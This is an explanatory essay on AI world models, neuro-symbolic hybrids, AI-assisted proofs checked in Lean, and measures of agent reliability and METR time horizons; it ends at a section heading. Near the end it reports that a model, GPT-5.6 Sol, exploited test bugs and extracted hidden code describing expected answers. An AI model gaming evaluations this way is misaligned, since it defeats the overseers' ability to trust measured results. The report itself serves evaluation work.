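The network made errors because it lost track of the taxi's location. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When a journey was already long but still far from its destination, which was very rare in training, the pattern for the current intersection weakened. The pattern for another intersection could then become stronger, and the network gave a turn that was legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

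But they also found that the networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. The original study's two most famous results, the impossible map and the collapse after a few detours, therefore came from different networks with different faults.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a random detour per turn | 69% | 99% |
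| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read reliably | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Next intersections they could read correctly | 23.5% | 89.2% |

Either fault can send the taxi the wrong way, but anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know which one did. The table also fits what Redhardt and colleagues found about variety in training data. Random walks include many wrong turns, whereas shortest routes include none and so never show a model what to do after one.

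The episode also shows that a network's behaviour is a poor guide to what it represents. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of memorised answers, without any model of the game. The taxi network, by contrast, had a good model and still made illegal moves.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Neither Othello nor Manhattan requires a network to discover why things happen. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

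F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. If it had been using Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to do this well, but its predictions were poor.

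Vafa and colleagues then searched for the formula that best matched the forces the transformer predicted. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of one of the masses and not on distance. A simple method that had access to the planets' true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. They concluded that the transformer relied on separate rules of thumb for different cases.

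In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not work out gravity. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the training data largely fixed this.

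The network's predictions were now good, but it still had not found Newton's law. It had found Kepler's ellipses. What changed this was limiting how much of the past it could see. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration depends on the force at the current position, so two positions are enough to predict the next. When the network received only two positions, the researchers could read the force from its activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it received 100, they could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well (R² of about 0.9). The network that received 100 positions also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

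Training to predict can therefore produce a model that predicts well but is no use for other questions. Like Andreas's orrery, an ellipse shows where a planet will be but not what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Liu and colleagues got a different result without building in a law of gravity, but they chose the amount of history that Newton's law requires, which is easier when you already know the law. They also used a simpler set-up, with a single Sun of fixed mass, and did not test whether the network used the force it had encoded.

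### Marcus's case from chess

All these networks were small and learned from a single kind of data. For LLMs, most of the evidence comes from their mistakes. Marcus's main example is chess. ChatGPT gave a user the correct rule that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then broke it in a game. OpenAI's o3 attempted an illegal pawn capture that would have exposed its own king. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3 to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. Marcus also beat Grok 3 at tic-tac-toe played with y and z instead of X and O, and Grok 3 failed to detect his win.

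Marcus argues that LLMs can imitate chess openings because there are so many examples, but fail later in the game because they have no model of the board. This fits the pattern of errors, but the taxi network also gave illegal moves deep into unusual journeys, even though it had a map. Illegal moves show that something has gone wrong with a model's use of the board, but researchers have to examine the inside of the model to find out what.

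Vafa and colleagues tested LLMs more directly in 2024, with puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues would be consistent with each set. It scored only 0.21 on the test of whether it treated such sets as equivalent. In a small 2025 experiment, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed to work out the forces on a planet from its positions and ten example values. The prompt did not say that the values were forces, so the experiment tested whether the models would recognise gravity, not whether they knew the formula.

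Current LLMs play much better chess. ChessBench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* puts GPT-6 Astra at about 1996 after 61 games and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867 after only 11. The website Lichess starts new players at 1500 on this scale. It would be very hard to reach such ratings by copying openings, because by the middle of a game the position is usually new. Leading models still occasionally make illegal moves, which ordinary chess programs never do.

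LLMs still have no world model in Marcus's third sense of the term, and he is right that this causes a practical problem. If an LLM has learned something false about a person, there is no entry that people can look up and correct. But LLMs can write down explicit models. A reasoning model can list the pieces after every move, and GPT-6 Astra recorded the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games in its notes. People can read and check such notes, although the model might not follow them.

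### LeCun's alternative

LeCun's objection to LLMs is that text contains too little information about the physical world. His calculation appears in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家 that Sina carried in November. All the publicly available text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

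16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A four-year-old has taken in as much data through sight alone as the largest LLMs get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

The calculation compares amounts of data, which differ from how much can be learned from them. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text condenses what people have found worth writing down. Children who are blind from birth learn to reason without any of the 115 terabytes of visual data. The leading LLMs now learn from images too. The argument is more convincing for skills that people rarely put into words, such as how hard to grip an egg.

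One could train a network to predict every pixel of the next moment of a video, but LeCun thinks this wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which makes its predictions in a more abstract form:

1. A network called an encoder turns the current observation, such as a few frames of video, into a list of numbers.
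2. A second encoder does the same for what happens next.
3. A predictor receives the first list, and any action the agent takes, and tries to predict the second list.
4. Training reduces the distance between the predicted list and the actual one.

Because the system never has to reproduce the image, the encoders can leave out the leaves and keep the position of an approaching car. But they could also leave out everything and always produce lists of zeros, which would make every prediction accurate but useless. Designers prevent this by, for example, making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, or penalizing lists that vary too little from one observation to another.

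To plan, the system encodes a picture of its goal, such as a cup on a shelf. It then runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, observes the result, and plans again. The predictor is a world model in the second sense, a simulator. The designers know which part of the network it is, so nobody has to search for it.

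LeCun's complaint that errors accumulate in LLMs also applies here, since each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. The planets that fell into the Sun were an example. Replanning after every action limits this accumulation, but a robot that has to plan 50 steps ahead still needs accurate predictions.

The best-known robot result for this design is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former team at Meta published in June 2025. The team trained it on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then control arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place objects. About 62 hours is a small amount of robot data for such a result, but the tasks were short, and people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals.

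LeCun has since left Meta. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that his company AMI Labs is building world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. In October 2026 he made his case again in Seoul, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He accepted that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics, which he said involve predictable sequences. As evidence of their limits, he said that no robot can do a task without training and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. These are real gaps in what AI can do, but they are not evidence that his design will fill them.

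### Can a language model control a robot?

A month later, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), which tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

If LLMs learned nothing useful about the physical world, GPT-6.2 Astra should have scored close to zero. The result therefore counts against the strongest version of LeCun's view. It also casts some doubt on his remark about robots, because the model is not a specialised robot controller. But the model failed in the other 39 episodes, and the test was a simulation, where falls cause no damage. The score also does not show whether the model predicted the effects of its actions or mostly reacted to each new situation. As with the taxi example, finding out would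 require looking inside the model or testing it in situations where only prediction helps.

The Artificial Analysis score comes from a simulated humanoid and V-JEPA 2's from real robot arms, so the two cannot be compared directly. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same robot, tasks and amount of practice.

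## Are the most successful systems already hybrids?

LeCun wants to replace LLMs with a different kind of network, while advocates of hybrids want to add symbolic components to them. Marcus thinks the leading companies have already done this without acknowledging it. Several of the best-known results in AI mathematics came from a neural network working with a symbolic program. How strongly they support the case for hybrids depends on what the symbolic program contributed.

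### Where the symbols go

In a January 2026 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), one member remarked that most AI systems are hybrids, either because they stitch several tools together or because their designs borrow from each other. That description covers at least four quite different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | What the symbolic part guarantees |
|---|---|---|
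| The model calls a tool | An LLM writes and runs a short program to work out a loan repayment | The arithmetic is right, though the model may have chosen the wrong formula |
| A verifier accepts or rejects the model's proposals | An LLM suggests a plan and a simulator tries it out | No plan that breaks the stated rules gets through |
| Rules shape the network itself | Training penalises outputs that contradict a rule | Usually nothing, though violations become rarer |
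| Symbolic programs help only in training | A model practises on problems whose answers a program can check | Nothing once training is over |

The third arrangement is the least familiar. Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, treat truth as a number between 0 and 1. Take the rule "if X is a sister of Y, then X is female". If the network gives the first part a truth value of a and the second part b, one common formula gives the whole rule a truth value of

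1 − a + ab

A network that is 90% sure Alice is Dan's sister but only 20% sure she is female scores 1 − 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28 on the rule that sisters are female. Training then pushes the score towards 1 by making the network more confident that Alice is female or less confident that she is Dan's sister. Other training data may push the opposite way, so the trained network can follow the rule only most of the time.

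Nearly every reasoning model fits the last row, because programs check many of the model's answers during reinforcement learning. If that makes a model a hybrid, then almost all the leading LLMs are hybrids, including those that answer without any tools.

### A plan goes round the loop

Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo design belongs in the second row. Consider the Blocksworld problem from earlier, in which block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to put A on B. The loop might run like this:

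1. The LLM proposes a plan: pick up A, stack A on B.
2. The surrounding software translates the plan into a notation that the verifier can read.
3. The verifier simulates the plan. The rules allow the robot to pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, so the verifier rejects the first step and reports that C is on A.
4. The software adds this report to the prompt, and the LLM tries again: unstack C from A, stack C on B, pick up A, stack A on B.
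5. The verifier rejects the last step, because C is now on B.
6. The LLM proposes putting C on the table instead. This plan works, and the loop ends.

A larger problem can have several verifiers, which Kambhampati calls critics. For a holiday plan, one critic might check that the trains connect and another that the cost is within budget. LLMs can serve as critics for matters of taste, such as whether an itinerary is too rushed, because nobody knows how to check those formally.

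If the formal critics and their rules are correct, the loop never outputs an invalid plan. But it can't find a plan the LLM never proposes. Kambhampati and his colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% of the Mystery versions, in which the actions had misleading names. The verifier was equally accurate on both, and the difference came from the quality of GPT-4's proposals.

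A symbolic planner could have solved these Blocksworld problems on its own in moments. The loop is more useful where nobody has written a full description of the problem, but a verifier needs such a description too. Kambhampati argues that an LLM can draft the description and an expert can correct it once, after which the verifier can use it for every later problem of the same kind.

### Adding a point, proving a step

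Google DeepMind built the two most famous hybrids in mathematics. AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, combines a language model with a symbolic engine that derives facts about a diagram from rules of geometry and algebra.

Suppose a triangle ABC has AB equal to AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine first derives everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't include the goal, the language model adds a new element, such as the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so the engine can show that they are congruent and that the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems, these steps may have to repeat many times.

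Rules alone don't work well for choosing which point to add, since there are infinitely many options. The language model learned to choose from about 100 million examples made without human proofs. The researchers' software drew random diagrams, the engine derived facts about them, and a program traced each fact back to the points its proof required. When a proof needed a point that wasn't in the fact itself, the model learned from that example to add such a point.

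AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9. Its symbolic engine solved 14 without the language model. Shiven Sinha and colleagues later solved 21 with purely symbolic methods on a laptop, so much of AlphaGeometry's success did not depend on deep learning.

AlphaProof covers other areas of mathematics and works in Lean. At each point in a proof, its network is given what remains to be proved and proposes a tactic, a command such as "split this into two cases". Lean carries out the tactic and returns either an error or the new list of things to prove. A search program explores the most promising branches, as a chess program explores moves, and the network is trained on the successful proofs.

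Too few problems existed in Lean for this training, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. Many translations changed the meaning of the problem, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still practise on them, trying to disprove statements as well as prove them.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language for the systems, and some solutions took up to three days. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

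### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limits. Neither used a proof checker. The Olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

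DeepMind had therefore done better with less symbolic machinery. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work, said it had gone beyond rewards that a program can easily verify, because a proof several pages long is hard to mark automatically. A specialised design gave way to a more general one, which is the pattern Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson*.

The start-up Harmonic solved the same number of problems that summer with Aristotle, a system that writes formal proofs in Lean. At this level, an LLM could succeed with or without a proof checker, but Olympiad proofs are short enough for an expert to check in an afternoon.

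### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and it became the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a simple version. If each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, one could predict roughly how many primes there are up to n. Under the hypothesis, the true count differs from this prediction by at most about √n. For the roughly 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, that is a difference of at most about one million.

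On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, the argument descends from a method that Stepanov used on a related problem about curves. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that vanishes several times at each of them. For example, (x − 1)³ vanishes three times at 1, because its first and second derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree d can vanish at most d times in total. If it vanishes m times at each of N solutions, then

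N ≤ d / m

so a larger m gives a tighter limit. The difficulty is that whole numbers have no derivatives, which leaves nothing obvious to play the part of m.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to a comparable setting for the real problem. Claude then, he says, "far outpaced me near the finish line". It proposed to imitate repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, which convert functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand.

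The two had worked together for months. Alpöge's timeline for this proof runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. His guidance probably mattered a great deal. Anthropic says that when someone earlier asked Claude to work on the hypothesis, it found a new related result but no proof.

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code, containing some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but no paper. He says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first claimed a prose version ran to over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000.

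### Checking a proof that nobody has read

In Lean, a small core program called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel works correctly, it makes no difference who or what wrote the proof. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out what else people should check when AI writes the code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers his four questions for this proof:

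- **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** The proof uses the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, which experts had already examined.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **Does it prove that statement, and not one with a quietly altered definition?** Two independent programs compared the statements and found them identical.
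- **Could a bug in Lean have let a false step through?** Several checkers written by different people in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The last question matters because, according to Aaronson, past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes. He ran these tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but anyone can repeat them without it.

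On 21 November, the day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities said they had full confidence in the proof. Hardly anyone would have believed it without Lean. An expert who had read Alpöge's outline told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

So the proof needed a symbolic checker to convince people. It is less clear whether Claude also needed one to find the proof. Lean's error messages may have helped it abandon approaches that would have failed, but the idea about theta lifts did not come from Lean.

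### One prompt, one agent

OpenAI's results from the previous month involved much less human help. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems in the company's 6 October release. (*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 results from Quanta Magazine.) OpenAI said that a single AI agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

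One of the papers proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the count of primes up to x differs from the prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8) instead of √x. It was an exception to OpenAI's usual procedure and probably took far more computation.

The model made substantial progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, and OpenAI counts 63% of that 9% as fully solved. This is a remarkable record for research mathematics, but the model still failed on most of the problems. To publish only the successes, a company needs a way to tell them from the failures.

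About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the others after they turned out to be wrong. A further 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level. Aaronson observed on 20 November that several AI results had needed retracting, none of which had a Lean certificate.

This observation is weaker statistical evidence than it seems. If Lean made no difference, the chance that all three withdrawn papers would come from the 55% without Lean code would still be about 17%. The three also failed because of the same sign error, so they are closer to one independent case than to three. The better reason to trust Lean is that its kernel rejects a sign error wherever it occurs.

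Lean code can also check the wrong thing. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, according to Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper announces a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Torres describes a related problem that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in another OpenAI result, about the equations of fluid flow. Its Lean proof did not follow the written proof, so Lean's approval did not show whether the written argument worked.

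AI may soon make it much easier to supply the missing code. In September 2026, an Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Buzzard reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026). He had been working on the same task by a different route. After OpenAI's release, seven specialists in formalisation, including Avigad and Buzzard, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally.

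### Can the method leave mathematics?

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but argued that people were drawing the wrong lesson from it. In his view, the proof depended on an exceptional mathematician, a symbolic system made for mathematics, and Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that many people had built over several years. He argued that medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little outside chess.

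Some of this understates Claude's part. Marcus wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques, but Alpöge credits Claude with its central idea. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and the company announced the result a day after its stock-market debut, so one might discount his praise a little. Still, he was giving away credit for the most famous result of his career. Claude and Alpöge also produced about eight times as much Lean code as Mathlib contains. OpenAI's model reached most of its results without an expert guide, though none of those results was as hard as the Riemann hypothesis.

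Marcus's point about checking is much stronger. Suppose that a fraction p of a model's proposals are right, and that a verifier accepts all of these but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p) f)

If 1% of a model's proposals are right and the verifier accepts all of those plus one in every thousand wrong ones, about 91% of the accepted answers are right. That share falls to about 17% if the verifier accepts one in every twenty wrong answers. On harder problems, a smaller share of the proposals is right, so the verifier has to be better. Lean accepts practically no wrong proofs, so a model can make any number of bad attempts without much risk that people will believe one.

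The main reply to Marcus is that people can also test results in fields other than mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including research on AI itself. Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that progress will be fastest where results are easy to check, but Yudkowsky thinks those fields include some of the most consequential ones.

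Answers also vary in how quickly and thoroughly they can be checked. Programmers can test software within seconds, but ordinary tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A drug trial takes years. A flaw in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties disagree and a court has to decide.

LLMs may be able to do some of this checking themselves. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been trying to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Within about eight hours, several people had written to Vakil with problems that AI models had helped them find. Torres mentions no Lean code in describing this. Such criticism could help in law or medicine, where much of the work is long written arguments. But an LLM's f is much higher than Lean's, and nobody knows how high it is for a new kind of question.

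### Were the advocates of symbols right?

Some predictions by advocates of hybrids have held up better than others. AlphaProof and the Riemann proof both follow the guess-and-check pattern that Kambhampati recommended in 2024. Marcus says that in the same year he predicted verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. But Kambhampati also argued that LLMs could not plan by themselves, and Gemini 3.1 Pro now rivals a leading symbolic planner without using tools. The claim that neural networks need symbolic parts to reason about hard problems has held up worst, because the Olympiad models of 2025 used no symbolic parts while answering.

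Using a symbolic tool is also different from needing symbols in the architecture. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The referees eventually said they were 99% certain that it was right. Hales wanted more certainty, so he led a project that spent over a decade turning it into a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. His use of a proof checker was not taken as evidence that his brain lacked a symbolic component.

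Claude's use of Lean is no better evidence about what happens inside Claude. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about the inner workings of a mind, so testing it on an LLM means looking inside the network, as Yang and colleagues did when they found something like variables in Llama3-70B. AlphaGeometry is a better example for the symbolic side, because its network only suggests points to add to a diagram and couldn't prove anything without the symbolic engine.

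Symbolic programs also use little computing power and energy, whether or not networks can reason. Case and Danger's purely symbolic program, which solved 13.33% of one set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, needed only an ordinary processor. Marcus cites an experiment by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz in which a hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rivals. He concedes that its designers built it for one purpose, and that he would prefer a general system that can work out what each new problem requires. An LLM that writes and runs a different program for every problem is already fairly close to such a system.

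## How reliable are current systems in practice?

A proof checker lets mathematicians discard an AI system's failed attempts and keep the one that works. Someone who asks a chatbot to change a flight has no such check and may well act on the first answer. They need to know how often the system fails, on which requests, and how much damage a failure does.

An average score leaves most of this out. Suppose a system succeeds at a task 90% of the time. If each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding eight times running is

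0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

If a system succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, called pass@8, is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%. Its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Pass@8 matters to a mathematician who can use a proof checker to find a correct attempt, while an airline that lets the system handle refunds unsupervised should care about how often it succeeds every time.

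A system can also average 90% by always succeeding at nine tasks out of ten and always failing at the tenth. Once people know which task it fails at, they can do that one themselves and trust the system with the rest.

### Four things to measure

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton proposed measures for distinguishing such systems. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing judge reliability, then chose four dimensions and applied them to agents, which are LLMs that use tools to carry out tasks.

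| Dimension | What it asks | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Ran every task five times |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change slightly? | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Asked for its confidence after each task |
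| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Had an LLM look for broken rules and rate their severity |

The main measure of consistency uses p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. Success varies most from run to run when p is 0.5, where the variance p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

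which the researchers average over all tasks. If an agent approves the same refund request in three runs out of five, and approval is correct, p is 0.6 and its consistency on that task is only 0.04. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth scores 1. Five runs give a rough estimate, however. An agent whose success depended on a coin toss would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five tosses never split evenly.

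The researchers measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its original accuracy. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when they reword its instructions scores 0.9.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated even though its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that the agent reported higher confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure.

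The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

### Two years of better scores

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

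Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains in reliability were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability also improved less than their accuracy.

Agents that could solve a task often solved it on some runs and failed on others, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever a model allowed it. That left only small sources of variation, such as rounding differences and server load. The agents usually chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in a different order. They coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the request.

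Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse than older ones. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Some of the lack of progress comes from how reliability is scored. An agent that always fails a task gets the top score of 1 for outcome consistency, so a model's score falls from 1 to 0.04 when it improves from no successes in five runs to three. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute that result to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Most models also scored close to the maximum for coping with tool failures and changed formats, which left little room for improvement. Neither point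 affects the findings about reworded requests and discrimination.

In response to the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, the researchers agree that a perfectly accurate model would be. But today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the output before it is used. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can work happily with an agent that fails unpredictably 10% of the time, but the same agent would be unacceptable if nobody checked its work.

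The study covers two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each, and no model as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

### Five-hour tasks and five-minute tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something easier to picture: how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR runs each model on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

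chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, H is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

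Those two figures imply that b is about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task. Its chance would reach 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A 50% horizon is an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had had a 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all six of METR's usual runs on fewer than 2% of the tasks. So a user who had tried the model on tasks of a particular kind would know much more about how reliably it does them than someone who knew only the average.

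Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. By then METR's tasks were too easy to give a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

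The trend in time horizons is more certain than their lengths. METR had to estimate how long humans would take on most of its new tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the tests, and in one case extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

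METR says that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If the gap between them is still as wide as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is about two and a half doublings behind, or nine months at the current pace. This result is compatible with the Princeton study, though it sounds much more encouraging. People who keep giving new models the same tasks will see failures become rare, but they will keep seeing failures if they give each new model longer tasks because it can now sometimes do them.

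### Outside the test suite

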